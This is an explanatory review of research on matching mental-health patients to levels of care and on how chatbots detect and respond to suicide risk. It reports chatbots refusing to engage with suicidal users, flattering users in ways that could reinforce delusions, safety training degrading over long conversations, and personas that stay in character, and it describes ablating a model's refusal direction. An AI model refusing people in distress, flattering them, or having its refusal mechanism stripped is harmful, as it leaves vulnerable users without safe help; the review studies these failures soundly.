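Delgadillo and colleagues compared stratified care with stepped care in four Talking Therapies services in northern England. They randomly assigned 30 clinicians to one of the two approaches, and these clinicians assessed 951 patients who went on to have treatment. In the stratified group, the clinician entered the patient's scores for depression, anxiety, impairment and personality traits, along with employment status and ethnicity. An algorithm estimated the patient's chance of full remission and classed the case as standard or complex. It recommended high-intensity treatment for complex cases and for conditions that need it according to guidelines, and low-intensity treatment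 for everyone else. The clinician and patient then made the final choice together.

Among patients who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 at the start, the main outcome was the share whose score fell by at least six points and ended below 10.

| Patients | Improved under stratified care | Improved under stepped care |
|---|---|---|
| All | 264 of 505 (52.3%) | 134 of 297 (45.1%) |
| Standard cases | 201 of 345 (58.3%) | 112 of 232 (48.3%) |
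| Complex cases | 63 of 160 (39.4%) | 22 of 65 (33.8%) |

Stratified care did better overall, at an extra cost of about £105 per patient, though its effect on anxiety was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected the benefit to come from complex cases, but the difference among those patients was not significant either. With only 225 complex cases, the trial could have missed a real benefit. The clear gain was among standard cases, most of whom the algorithm had not singled out.

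Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge that patients in the stratified group may have done better because more of them had high-intensity therapy, regardless of how complex their cases were. In that group 56.9% had it, compared with 29.1% in the stepped group. Some of the extra therapy went to standard cases. The stratified group had 160 complex cases, but 332 of its patients had high-intensity therapy, so at least 172 of its standard cases (41%) must have had it. In the stepped group, at most 35% of standard cases could have had it.

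Another problem with the rationale for stratified care is that the algorithm predicts who will do badly, while a service needs to know who would do better with more therapy. These may be different people. One patient may do as poorly after 20 sessions as after eight, while another with fairly good prospects may gain a lot from the extra sessions. Similarly, predicting that someone is at high risk of suicide does not show which kind of help would lower that risk.

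This makes the trial weak evidence for matching, though it doesn't prove that matching is useless. A better test would give a comparison group the same amount of high-intensity therapy but allocate it without the algorithm.

### Matching people to levels of care in Australia

Link-me, an Australian tool, also works by prediction. Patients answer 23 questions on matters such as their mental-health history, current symptoms and general health, according to Healio's *Prognosis-matched care may reduce psychological distress related to anxiety, depression* (2021). They do this on a tablet in their doctor's waiting room. The software then predicts how severe their depression or anxiety will be in three months and sorts them into three groups (minimal or mild, moderate, and severe).

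*Economic evaluation of a Decision Support Tool* (Chatterton, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes what each group received in a trial of the tool. People in the mild group saw a list of low-intensity options, including local services, websites, phone lines and apps, and got the links by email. People in the severe group could have up to eight contacts with a care navigator, who helped them draw up a care plan and find services. The trial left out the moderate group because of the services available at that level. These patients are probably the hardest to place, because they are nearest to the boundaries between groups.

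In *Clinical efficacy of a Decision Support Tool (Link-me)*, Fletcher, Spittal and colleagues randomly assigned 1,671 patients to this matched care or to usual care. They measured distress with the K10, a ten-question scale scored from 10 to 50. After six months, distress in the severe group had fallen about two points more with matched care than with usual care. The mild group showed no difference. Chatterton and colleagues report that by 12 months the difference in the severe group was no longer statistically significant, and that matched care had produced no gain in quality-adjusted life years.

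The result in the mild group is a discouraging sign for the use of chatbots that answer distress with a list of links, although people with mild symptoms had little room to improve. In the severe group, a human navigator stayed in touch with patients while they looked for care. The trial tested the tool and the navigators together, so its results cannot show whether using the tool to choose patients added any benefit. *Developing the Link-me+EMPHN Mental Health Model of Care* describes plans to bring the tool and navigators into more Australian general practices.

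Australia also has a national tool for choosing a level of care, the Initial Assessment and Referral Decision Support Tool (IAR-DST). A doctor or intake worker rates the person on eight domains:

1. symptoms and distress
2. risk of harm
3. functioning
4. other health conditions
5. past use of services
6. social stresses
7. support from family and others
8. motivation

The tool then recommends one of five levels, from self-management at Level 1 to acute and specialist care at Level 5. Australians call this system stepped care, but COORDINARE's *A stepped care approach to mental health service provision* explains that people do not have to start at Level 1. In practice, the system is closer to stratified care.

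Australian services had used the IAR-DST for years before anyone properly tested its validity. Dann, Vatter and Maguire (2025), in *Initial Assessment and Referral Decisions Tool (IAR-DST) Validity Study*, found no earlier data on whether the tool's levels agreed with other measures of need or predicted people's outcomes. Their government-funded study tested only whether the levels agreed with other measures.

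In 44,658 national records, practitioners assigned the level the tool had recommended 89% of the time. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a tool that recommended Level 3 for everyone would have matched practitioners 74% of the time. Practitioners also moved almost half of the people the tool had placed on Level 1, the lowest level, to a higher one.

Agreement was much lower when two people rated the same person independently. In 99 interviews, an intake officer without clinical training used the tool, and a clinical psychologist then used it on a recording of the same interview. They reached the same level in only 46.5% of cases. The psychologist's level was higher in 39.4% and lower in 14.1%. Only one psychologist took part, so some of the gap may reflect that person's caution.

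At a mental-health centre in the same study, clinical staff reviewed levels that intake officers had already set, and they changed only five of 221. The two settings differed in many ways, but one likely reason for the contrast is that people are more likely to accept an existing decision than to reach the same one independently. A company that relies on human reviewers to check its chatbot's flags may have the same problem.

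Dann and colleagues measured agreement between the two raters with weighted kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for risk of harm and 0.61 for functioning, but only about 0.3 for social stresses, support and motivation. This suggests that trained people using a structured interview can agree fairly well on how much danger someone is in, but much less on who could help them and whether they would accept help.

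The level of care a person gets also depends on which services are available. In one region, practitioners moved every Level 2 recommendation down to Level 1 and lowered 91% of Level 3 recommendations. Dann and colleagues suspect the practitioners did this to get people into the services that existed.

### Faster intake and more accurate allocation

Several services now use AI for part of the assessment. This can speed up intake without improving the final decision, so speed and decision quality need separate evidence.

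Limbic Access is a chatbot on the websites of some Talking Therapies services. It collects a new patient's details and their answers to the PHQ-9 and other questionnaires. A clinician then carries out the assessment and decides on treatment. Rollwage and colleagues, some of whom developed and sell the chatbot, compared 21,568 patients who referred themselves through it with 43,294 who came by other routes. The study did not randomly assign patients to a route, and those who used the chatbot were slightly less ill.

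The evidence that chatbot referrals speed up care is fairly good. Assessments took 42 minutes on average after a chatbot referral and 54 minutes otherwise. Patients referred by a chatbot also waited about two days less for the assessment and five days less for treatment.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Rollwage and colleagues counted how many patients later changed treatment level, and treated a change as a sign that the first allocation had been wrong. Of the patients referred through the chatbot, 5.8% changed level, compared with 10.5% of the others. But in stepped care, patients who do not improve should move up. A low rate could mean that clinicians chose well at the start, or that they failed to move up some patients who needed it.

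If the chatbot did improve allocation, it was most likely because clinicians had more information beforehand. But patients who gave the extra clinical information were no less likely to change level of care than those who skipped it. Only 153 of the patients who skipped it finished treatment, so that comparison could easily have missed an effect.

In the study, 58% of people referred through the chatbot recovered, compared with 27% of the others. A different referral form seems unlikely to double the recovery rate by itself, and the two groups probably differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Rollwage and colleagues argue against this explanation, citing another of their studies, in which recovery rates rose across whole services that adopted the chatbot.

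A hospital clinic in Kingston, Ontario, gave software a larger role. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence and Online Psychotherapy Initiative to Improve Access* (Stephenson, Eadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme for people on the clinic's waiting list. Staff redirected anyone in an emergency. Patients described their problems in their own words and filled in questionnaires. The software then recommended a level of care, based largely on the PHQ-9 score and the patient's estimated chance of finishing treatment. At least one author is affiliated with the company behind the software.

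The wait for care at the clinic fell from about seven months to two. Much of this drop probably came from extra treatment, because the programme offered every participant therapist-guided online therapy. Staff also shortened the waiting list without providing treatment when they closed 83 of the 294 files they followed up, because those people did not respond or had left Ontario.

As for accuracy, the software and a psychiatrist chose the same level for 72 of 101 patients. The software did worst with the patients who were most ill:

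| Psychiatrist's rating | Patients | Software agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 29 | 23 |
| Moderate | 51 | 43 |
| Severe | 18 | 3 |
| Inconclusive | 3 | 3 |

The software rated 12 of the 18 severe patients as moderate. The target for seeing a psychiatrist was one month for severe patients and three months for moderate ones, so these patients could have waited two months longer if staff had relied on the software's rating alone. However, it flagged all three patients whom staff considered at high risk. Stephenson and colleagues point out that every patient had a clinician who could reassess them, and that some care on the waiting list is better than none. They compared the software with only one psychiatrist, and another might have rated some patients differently.

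### Language models as assessors

Newer research tests whether large language models can carry out the assessment themselves. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a small Google model by having it interview simulated patients and rewarding it for good interviews. They then tested it on 256 simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. In 12.9% of these cases, the trained model treated acute risks as less urgent than they were, compared with 30.5% for the same model without the training.

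In another part of the study, psychiatrists played patients and others graded the transcripts. The graders judged the trained model's treatment recommendations comprehensive and appropriate in 46.7% of interviews. It took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with eight for the untrained model, so some of its advantage probably came from asking more questions. It still left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of a separate set of simulated interviews. A filter that scans replies for harmful text would not catch such an omission.

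No real patients took part, and larger models might do better. But other studies also suggest that models are better at noticing a problem than at judging how serious it is. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* reports that models could detect risk of suicide, partner violence and substance misuse, but their severity judgements still needed careful calibration. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with physicians' decisions on 39,375 emergency patients of all kinds. The models struggled most when triage depended on severity, and none agreed with the physicians closely enough to work alone. The Ontario software showed the same pattern.

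A model's answer can also depend on how a person describes the problem. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models the same 19 cases, written as if by a clinician, a relative or the person concerned. Many models gave clinicians something like a colleague's opinion and gave everyone else simpler, more hedged advice. The study covered kinds of treatment, not levels of care, and the researchers did not mark answers right or wrong because experts often disagree. Still, a model that does well on clinical case notes may respond differently to a user who types "im barely getting thru work".

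### What an AI companion lacks

If the woman who talks to a chatbot most nights were a Talking Therapies patient, she would fill in the PHQ-9 at every session. Her practitioner could see her score rise from 9 to 16 even if she never said anything alarming. The chatbot has far more text from her, but a change like this is harder to measure there because she hasn't answered the same questions at regular intervals.

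A companion could ask the PHQ-9's nine questions every two weeks, but some users would probably refuse. When 32 former patients tried Limbic's chatbot, 12 found the list of questions long and potentially overwhelming, and eight found the questions emotionally difficult. The PHQ-9 also measures only depression, so it could miss a user who was becoming manic.

Scores are of little use unless someone acts on them. Low-intensity treatment lasts at most eight sessions, after which the patient and the service must decide what comes next. Conversations with a companion have no set end and can continue for years without the user getting better. A company could build in a review, perhaps with a rule like Hamburg's 20%. But doctors in Hamburg applied that rule to patients they had diagnosed and could question further, so the company would have to test it again on its own users.

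The next step in care is probably the hardest part for a companion to supply. Hamburg's doctors had an online list of services with openings. Limbic's chatbot can book an assessment directly in the service's calendar once the patient has answered the question about suicidal thoughts. Link-me's navigators could draw on funds for patients who could not afford a service. Most companions can name a service but cannot book a place in one. Booking would require agreements with local providers that have room.

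Companions also have no clinician to screen people before they start. Talking Therapies sends acutely suicidal people elsewhere before treatment begins, but a companion's user may become suicidal at any time. A fortnightly questionnaire would be too slow to catch this, so the companion would also have to check every message for signs of immediate danger.

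## How chatbots detect risk in a message or short exchange

To detect a sudden crisis, a system has to check each message as it arrives. Developers can build this check from three parts: the chat model that writes the replies, a separate classifier that scores each message for risk, and a rule that sets the response to each score. One part can fail while the others work, so testing one part may reveal little about the whole system.

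### The parts of a detection system

Developers teach the chat model during training how to respond to signs of danger. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer users to crisis lines. It also trains the model to refuse requests for suicide or self-harm instructions and offer local crisis resources instead, according to its announcement of the Trusted Contact feature. A chat model can ask users what they meant, which is a great advantage in detecting risk. But its replies don't come with a risk score that staff could check or adjust, and it may respond differently to the same message at different times.

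A classifier only sorts text, for example by giving each message one score from 0 to 1 for suicide risk and another for violence. Developers can measure its sensitivity and specificity directly by running it on thousands of messages that clinicians have labelled. But it can't generate follow-up questions, and if it processes each message separately, it can't take into account that the user was describing a film two messages earlier.

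The rule determines which hand-over step a score triggers. Suppose a company shows a crisis-line banner whenever the suicide score reaches 0.7. The man who has written a letter to each member of his family never mentions suicide, so a classifier might give his message 0.5. It might give 0.9 to a novelist who pastes in a scene about an overdose. The banner would then appear for the novelist but not for the man. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would show it to the man, but also to everyone else whose message scores between 0.5 and 0.7. The novelist would still see it by mistake, because any threshold low enough to include the man's message also includes the novelist's higher-scoring one.

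A rule can also fail when the score is right. It might give a user in Canada a British phone number, or cover suicide but have no step for psychosis, so that a correct flag for psychosis triggers no action.

Several kinds of message are hard for any classifier to judge. Some people hint, or use slang such as "unalive", which helps posts get past filters on social media. Others exaggerate, and "this meeting makes me want to die" is nearly always a complaint about the meeting. Dark humour is harder, because people sometimes joke about thoughts they really have. Fiction causes a similar problem, since a user can give their own thoughts to a character. A classifier trained mostly on English may also have had few examples of how people hint at suicide in Polish or Tamil. When a message gets a middling score, it may be sensible to have the chat model ask the user about it before anything else happens,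 as an unsure person would.

### Verily's filter and its rivals

The most detailed published test of a classifier for mental-health crises comes from Verily, the American health technology company that built it. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes the classifier, a large language model with detailed instructions that works in two stages. It first decides whether a message shows a crisis of any kind. If so, it assigns the message to one or more of eight types: abuse, neglect, eating-disorder behaviour, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse and violence towards others. A company could use the type to choose a service, since someone whose partner hits them needs different help from someone who is hearing voices.

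Real crisis messages are too sensitive to collect easily, so the team used language models to write 1,800 messages, half of them showing a crisis. More than half had spelling, grammar or punctuation mistakes, and nearly half used texting shorthand. Two clinicians labelled them all. The team also used 794 messages written by people, taken from a public collection by the chip company NVIDIA. These centred on suicide and self-harm, and half showed a crisis. On both datasets, the team compared Verily's filter with two general-purpose filters, NVIDIA's NeMo and OpenAI's omni-moderation, which companies use to catch many kinds of unsafe content.

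| Filter | Sensitivity, simulated messages | Specificity, simulated messages | Sensitivity, second dataset | Specificity, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| NVIDIA NeMo | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |

On the simulated messages, Verily's filter missed nine of 900 crises and wrongly flagged seven of 900 ordinary messages. But the ordinary messages were about things like appointments, insurance, test results and diet, which are not hard to tell from a threat of suicide. None was a dark joke or a page from a novel. On the second dataset, where the harmless messages were probably closer to the harmful ones, the filter flagged 14% of the harmless messages (about 56 of 397), compared with 0.8% on the simulated ones. The 14% figure is likely to be the better guide to how the filter would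 treat people who are sad, angry or grieving but not in danger.

Most of the simulated crises were also easy to spot, because the writer stated the danger outright in 91% of them. About 80 were ambiguous. The filter missed only nine crises in total, so it must have caught at least 71 of the ambiguous ones, which is a good result. However, the team's example of an ambiguous message, from someone who is scared and feels they are always "walking on eggshells" around a man, is a much plainer sign than the letters.

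The comparison with the rival filters is less one-sided than it looks from the first two columns. Neither rival covers all the types of crisis that Verily included, so both were bound to miss many of the simulated messages. On the second dataset, which better matched the rivals' purpose, the gap in sensitivity between Verily's filter and OpenAI's shrank from 57 percentage points to 10, and the three filters' specificities did not differ significantly. NVIDIA had trained its filter on some of those messages, which may have given it an unfair advantage.

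Verily also had a stake in the result. Eight of the nine authors worked for the company and held shares in it, including both clinicians who labelled the simulated messages. One of them also helped relabel the second dataset. The same team built the filter, designed the test and scored the results, though this doesn't make the labels wrong.

The two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on the simulated messages, with a kappa of 0.99, another sign that the messages were easy. Experts agreed much less in *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues), where four of them sorted 206 messages from public mental-health datasets into six types of crisis or none. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.55. When one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. Seven options leave more room for disagreement than two, and the experts seldom confused suicidal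 ideation with anything else. Still, a filter can hardly score 99% on messages that experts label differently.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only single messages in English and that filters tend to do worse in longer conversations. Newer benchmarks such as VERA-MH simulate those conversations. They recommend using the filter as a first screen and having people check its flags. That seems right, especially because half the messages in each test showed a crisis, whereas the share on a real platform would be far smaller.

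### How ChatGPT Health judged urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. Within days, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested how well it judged urgency. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 cases from across medicine. Three physicians decided how soon each patient needed care, on a four-level scale:

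1. stay at home and keep watch
2. see a doctor within weeks
3. see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
4. go to the emergency department now

The researchers entered each case in 16 versions that differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the patient passed on a misleading opinion, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of the four levels each time, which produced 960 replies.

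For half of the cases, the physicians settled on a single correct level. In these cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 replies about emergencies (52%), advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged patients who could have stayed at home in 83 of 128 replies (65%), mostly by one level, and never sent them to an emergency department. It did much better in the middle of the scale, where 93% of replies were correct at the second level and 77% at the third.

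The 52% figure, widely reported in the news, is based on 64 replies to only four case descriptions, each of either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. None of the four cases was psychiatric. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, the chatbot got all 128 replies right. The error rate across both sets was 17%. One of the journal's referees argued in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that the chatbot therefore looked better than the paper suggested. The same referee pointed out that the 16 versions of each case mostly got the same answer, so the study's 960 replies could not be counted as separate tests.

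The misleading opinions did affect the replies in cases where the physicians had accepted either of two levels. Replies changed level in 13.3% of these cases when the patient passed on such an opinion, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Nearly all changed replies stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Depressed people often hear from friends that they are only tired, so this part of the test would be worth repeating with psychiatric cases.

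An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the study did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). A later experiment partly supports this objection. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic version of all 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The cases either kept their original wording or were rewritten in the style of a patient, and the models were asked for either a letter for one of the four levels or an ordinary written answer. Two of the six models then assigned a level to each written answer.

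| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable level, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Written answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's style | Written answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |

With the original wording, the form of the answer barely affected the overall score. With the patient's wording, written answers scored almost six percentage points lower than letter answers. With either wording, the form of the answer had a far larger effect on the under-triage rate in the emergencies. In the patient-style emergencies, the written answers that counted as under-triage typically told the patient to get care the same day, and to go straight to an emergency department if, say, their blood sugar was high. The scoring models placed this advice at the third level. Across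 all 60 cases, about 60% of the patient-style written answers depended in this way on something the patient had yet to check or report. A physician on the team also doubted that the asthma patient needed an emergency department.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results cannot show that its advice was safe. They do show that a test can create errors by forcing a single choice. A suicide test would do the same if it marked a chatbot down for first asking the man with the letters whether he was safe tonight. But asking first helps only if the user answers, and a person in crisis may close the window.

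### The missing crisis banners

The Mount Sinai finding most relevant to hand-overs concerns a banner headed "Help is available", which appears below the chatbot's reply and links to the 988 crisis line. One of the study's 60 cases was a 27-year-old man who had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks and had thought of taking an overdose. When the case described only his symptoms and history, the banner appeared with all 16 replies. When the researchers added normal blood test results, it appeared with none of the 16.

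Blood tests have no bearing on how much danger he was in. All 32 replies still told him to see someone within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable. So the chat model seems to have detected the risk with or without the test results, while whatever controls the banner detected it only without them. A separate classifier may control the banner, and the test results may have made the message look like an ordinary medical question.

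At a referee's request, Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote five more suicide cases, for a total of seven. They wrote each case with and without test results, and collected 224 replies to the 14 descriptions. The banner appeared at least once for four descriptions and never in the 160 replies to the other ten. It appeared in 23 of 32 replies about a patient with worsening depression and daily suicidal thoughts who had not thought of a method. Three of the cases involved a patient who had thought of a method, and the banner appeared for only one of their six descriptions.

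The researchers concluded that the banner appeared more reliably for people at lower risk than for those at higher risk. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, called this particularly surprising. The counts lean only slightly that way. If one of six descriptions with a method triggered the banner, then three of the eight without a method must have done so, and a difference that small could easily be chance. In their reply to the referee, in the *Peer Review File*, the researchers themselves say they found no systematic relationship between the banner and the severity of the case. Mount Sinai also refers to users who described "specific plans for self-harm", but these patients had only had passing thoughts of an overdose. The Columbia scale places those thoughts at the third level of ideation and a specific plan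 at the fifth.

The evidence that the banner was unreliable is much stronger. It does not depend on comparing different patients, because the same man got the banner every time or never, depending on blood tests that should not have mattered. This also suggests that lowering the threshold would not be enough, because if blood tests can move a message across it, the scoring itself is flawed.

The researchers counted only banners and did not record whether the reply itself mentioned a crisis line. They tested the extra cases more than two weeks after the main set, perhaps on a different version of the software, and OpenAI may have changed the banner since. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates that help ChatGPT notice subtle or evolving signs of risk.

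### When a model notices risk but responds badly

Chatbots did poorly in some of the earlier tests. In 2025, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski tested 29 commercial chatbots and judged that none responded adequately to suicide risk. In another 2025 test, reported by HealthDay, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions related to suicide, 100 times each. Experts had sorted the questions into five levels of risk. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk questions directly, and none of the three chatbots ever gave a direct answer to the highest-risk ones. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the three middle levels. Deciding whether to hand a user over is hardest at those levels, because nearly everyone would agree about the lowest and highest.

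A more recent pilot study, *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration* (Keskin, Park and Bozkurt, 2026), found a better match between response and risk. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 60 short cases, divided equally among distress without suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts without a plan, and imminent risk. Gemini escalated more as the risk rose, and it suggested coping skills only when there was no suicidal risk. But it missed the risk in a case where the person only implied suicidal thoughts. One miss is too few to estimate a rate, but Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found the same weakness in all five models whose replies they tested on about 2,000 messages. They also found large differences between models. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, from 2025, gave very few harmful replies, while its older GPT-4o-mini gave markedly more, so newer models may well be better.

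Even when a model detects the danger, its reply may leave out something the person needs. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao on cases of depression in older people. ChatGPT identified all the warning signs in 48 of 60 replies, but gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of the 30 replies that needed one. The corresponding figures for Doubao were 34 of 60 and 4 of 30.

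Judd, Vaz and colleagues, in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, looked more closely at what such replies contain. They had 43 therapists and trainees play five fictional clients in conversation with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client disclosed seven things one after another, such as a past suicide attempt, a stay in a psychiatric hospital or hopelessness. The participants put each disclosure into their own words, then recorded whether the reply named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the person to reach out, gave a specific resource such as a crisis line, and invited them to keep talking.

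Sentio University's summary of the results, *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, reports that the model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support. But only 41% of the 829 replies gave a specific resource, and only 14% invited the person to continue. By the seventh disclosure, the model was about one-sixth as likely to offer that invitation as at the first. How often it named the risk also depended on what the person disclosed. In its first reply, the model had an estimated 85% chance of naming past self-harm without suicidal intent, but only a 27% chance of naming past suicidal thoughts.

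A reply that does not name a risk is only weak evidence that the model failed to detect it, since the model may have detected it and used gentler wording. The lack of invitations is more worrying for a hand-over because, if the conversation stops there, the model gets no information about whether the person is in danger now or means to call the number. Judd and colleagues tested just one model, with five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven disclosures, so the exact rates may not apply to commercial chatbots.

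Telling the chat model what the classifier has found might improve such replies. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Risk and Refusal* on eight models, most of them small, with about 3,200 social-media posts about suicide and self-harm. Each model answered every post under four conditions: with no extra information, with labels describing the post's content, with a protocol that clinicians had helped to write, and with both the labels and the protocol. The protocol told the model how to acknowledge what the person had written, check their immediate safety and help them find support. Another language model then checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information.

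With no extra information, some models often refused to engage. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused in 21% to 28% of its replies, depending on the dataset, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in 10% to 19%. Most of the others almost never refused, but many of their replies had at least one fault.

The labels reduced refusals in the models that refused most, but did not make replies safer. On posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, the share of Llama's replies with a fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%, and three other models also got significantly worse. This was partly because the models became more likely to recommend irrelevant resources or to escalate when they shouldn't have. The protocol worked much better, significantly reducing faults in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset even without the labels. With both the protocol and the labels, only 1.9% to 3.3% of replies to the Reddit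 posts had a fault.

Goel and colleagues also looked inside the models to find out why they refused. A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded these for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, none of them about suicide or self-harm, and subtracted one average from the other:

refusal direction = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

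The further a post's activations lay in this direction, the more likely Phi and Llama were to refuse to engage. The researchers then removed the activations' component in this direction while both models wrote their replies. Llama's refusals fell from 34% to almost none on a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many it had refused. So the mechanism that makes a model refuse harmful requests seems to contribute to its turning away people who say they are suicidal.

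After the refusal mechanism was removed, however, the share of Llama's replies with a fault rose from 48% to 72%, and the share that named the risk of suicide or self-harm fell from 74% to 53%.

Companies that build detection systems should pair each flag with instructions for the chat model, because telling it only that "this user may be suicidal" could make its next reply worse. There are two reasons to be cautious about the protocol. A language model graded the replies, and a single fault out of 29 was enough to count against a reply, so the percentages do not measure how many replies would have hurt anyone. The posts also all came from datasets about suicide and self-harm, so the study cannot show how often the protocol would lead a model to treat an ordinary bad day as a crisis.

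### Companions that stay in character

Most of these tests used general chatbots or the models behind them. Companion apps add a persona, which could affect each part of the system differently.

The chat model is the part most affected by the chatbot's persona. A company might instruct it to play a devoted girlfriend or a sarcastic vampire and never to admit to being an AI. If the user then writes "I can't do this any more", giving a crisis-line number would break character, and a model trained to follow instructions may stay in role and beg the user not to leave, even if it has detected the risk.

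The classifier does not need to see the persona's instructions, so they need not affect its score. But in role-play the user's messages are also part of the story. People may write about death, blood and despair without being in any danger, and a classifier trained on ordinary messages would probably flag many of their messages. If the false alarms annoy users, the company has a reason to raise the threshold for role-play. The classifier would then miss more of the people who use a character to describe their own feelings.

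When the risk score is high enough, the app could pause the story, drop the persona for one message and ask whether the user is talking about the character or about themselves. That would interrupt some harmless stories, but only briefly.

The persona's effect in practice is hard to judge. Companion chatbots gave poorer replies in Brewster and colleagues' simulations, which fits the persona explanation. But those products were also less likely to have a policy on self-harm, so their makers may have put less work into safety or used weaker models. Researchers could separate these explanations by sending the same messages to the same model with and without a persona.

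## How chatbots judge risk over a long conversation

A filter that checks one message at a time can catch a sudden crisis, but people often reveal risk gradually. Someone may start by describing a bad week at work, mention later that they are drinking to get to sleep, and only near the end say that they can't see the point of going on. Each message alone may not be alarming enough to flag, so the chatbot has to consider them together and revise its first impression.

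### Why long conversations are harder

A conversation can start well and become unsafe later. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots that never return to an ambiguous remark, repeat the same reassurance while the person gets worse, or keep giving the same advice after the person's situation has changed. Advice to spend a few quiet days alone, for example, might suit someone exhausted by work but not someone who turns out to be suicidal. Risks also occur together. A person who describes an abusive partner may also be suicidal, and a chatbot responding to one problem may not ask about the other.

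Chatbots can also become less safe as a conversation gets longer. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges, according to the article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. ChatGPT might name a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's own rules. According to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, also covered in the article, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he did.

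Sword Health, a company with its own mental-health benchmark, warns that chatbots often flatter users or reassure them too much, which can strengthen harmful beliefs. Agreeing that a colleague's behaviour sounds odd is harmless in most conversations. But if the user is becoming psychotic and thinks the whole office is watching them, ten such replies in a row may help confirm the delusion, even though a reviewer who read any one of them might see nothing wrong.

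### How a simulated conversation works

Researchers cannot ethically test chatbots on suicidal people, and having actors play them is slow and expensive. Most tests of long conversations therefore use three language models. One plays the patient, another is the chatbot under test, and the third, the judge, scores the transcript.

VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, works this way. Spring Health, an American mental-health company, developed it and published the code. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe the steps:

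1. Clinicians, with some help from language models, create 100 fictional people. Thirty are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and ten at no risk. They also differ in age, history, recent troubles and how openly they talk about suicidal thoughts.
2. A language model plays each person in two separate conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns each. Neither side follows a script.
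3. The judge answers up to 35 questions about each transcript, most of them yes or no, such as whether the chatbot failed to give a crisis resource. The most serious faults come first.
4. The answers produce a rating on each of five dimensions: detecting risk, confirming it, guiding the person to human care, holding a supportive conversation, and respecting the limits of an AI.

On each dimension, the judge stops at the first fault it finds and bases the rating on how serious that fault is. Developers can therefore see what went wrong, and narrow questions also helped raters agree. But a different answer to a single question can move a rating from the best category to the worst.

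In early versions, the simulated users wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then told the model simulating them to match each person's way of writing and to leave if the conversation stopped being useful. Many of the simulated users now leave, apparently out of frustration.

### How replies change from turn to turn

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIM-VAIL, which scores each chatbot reply as well as the whole conversation. The reply scores show when a conversation went wrong, which an overall score does not. Each simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or a strong fear of abandonment. Each also has one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to agree with a distorted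 belief, approve a risky plan or become their closest companion. The researchers ran all 30 combinations three times against each of nine general-purpose models, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The judge rated how concerning each reply was, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (clearly harmful).

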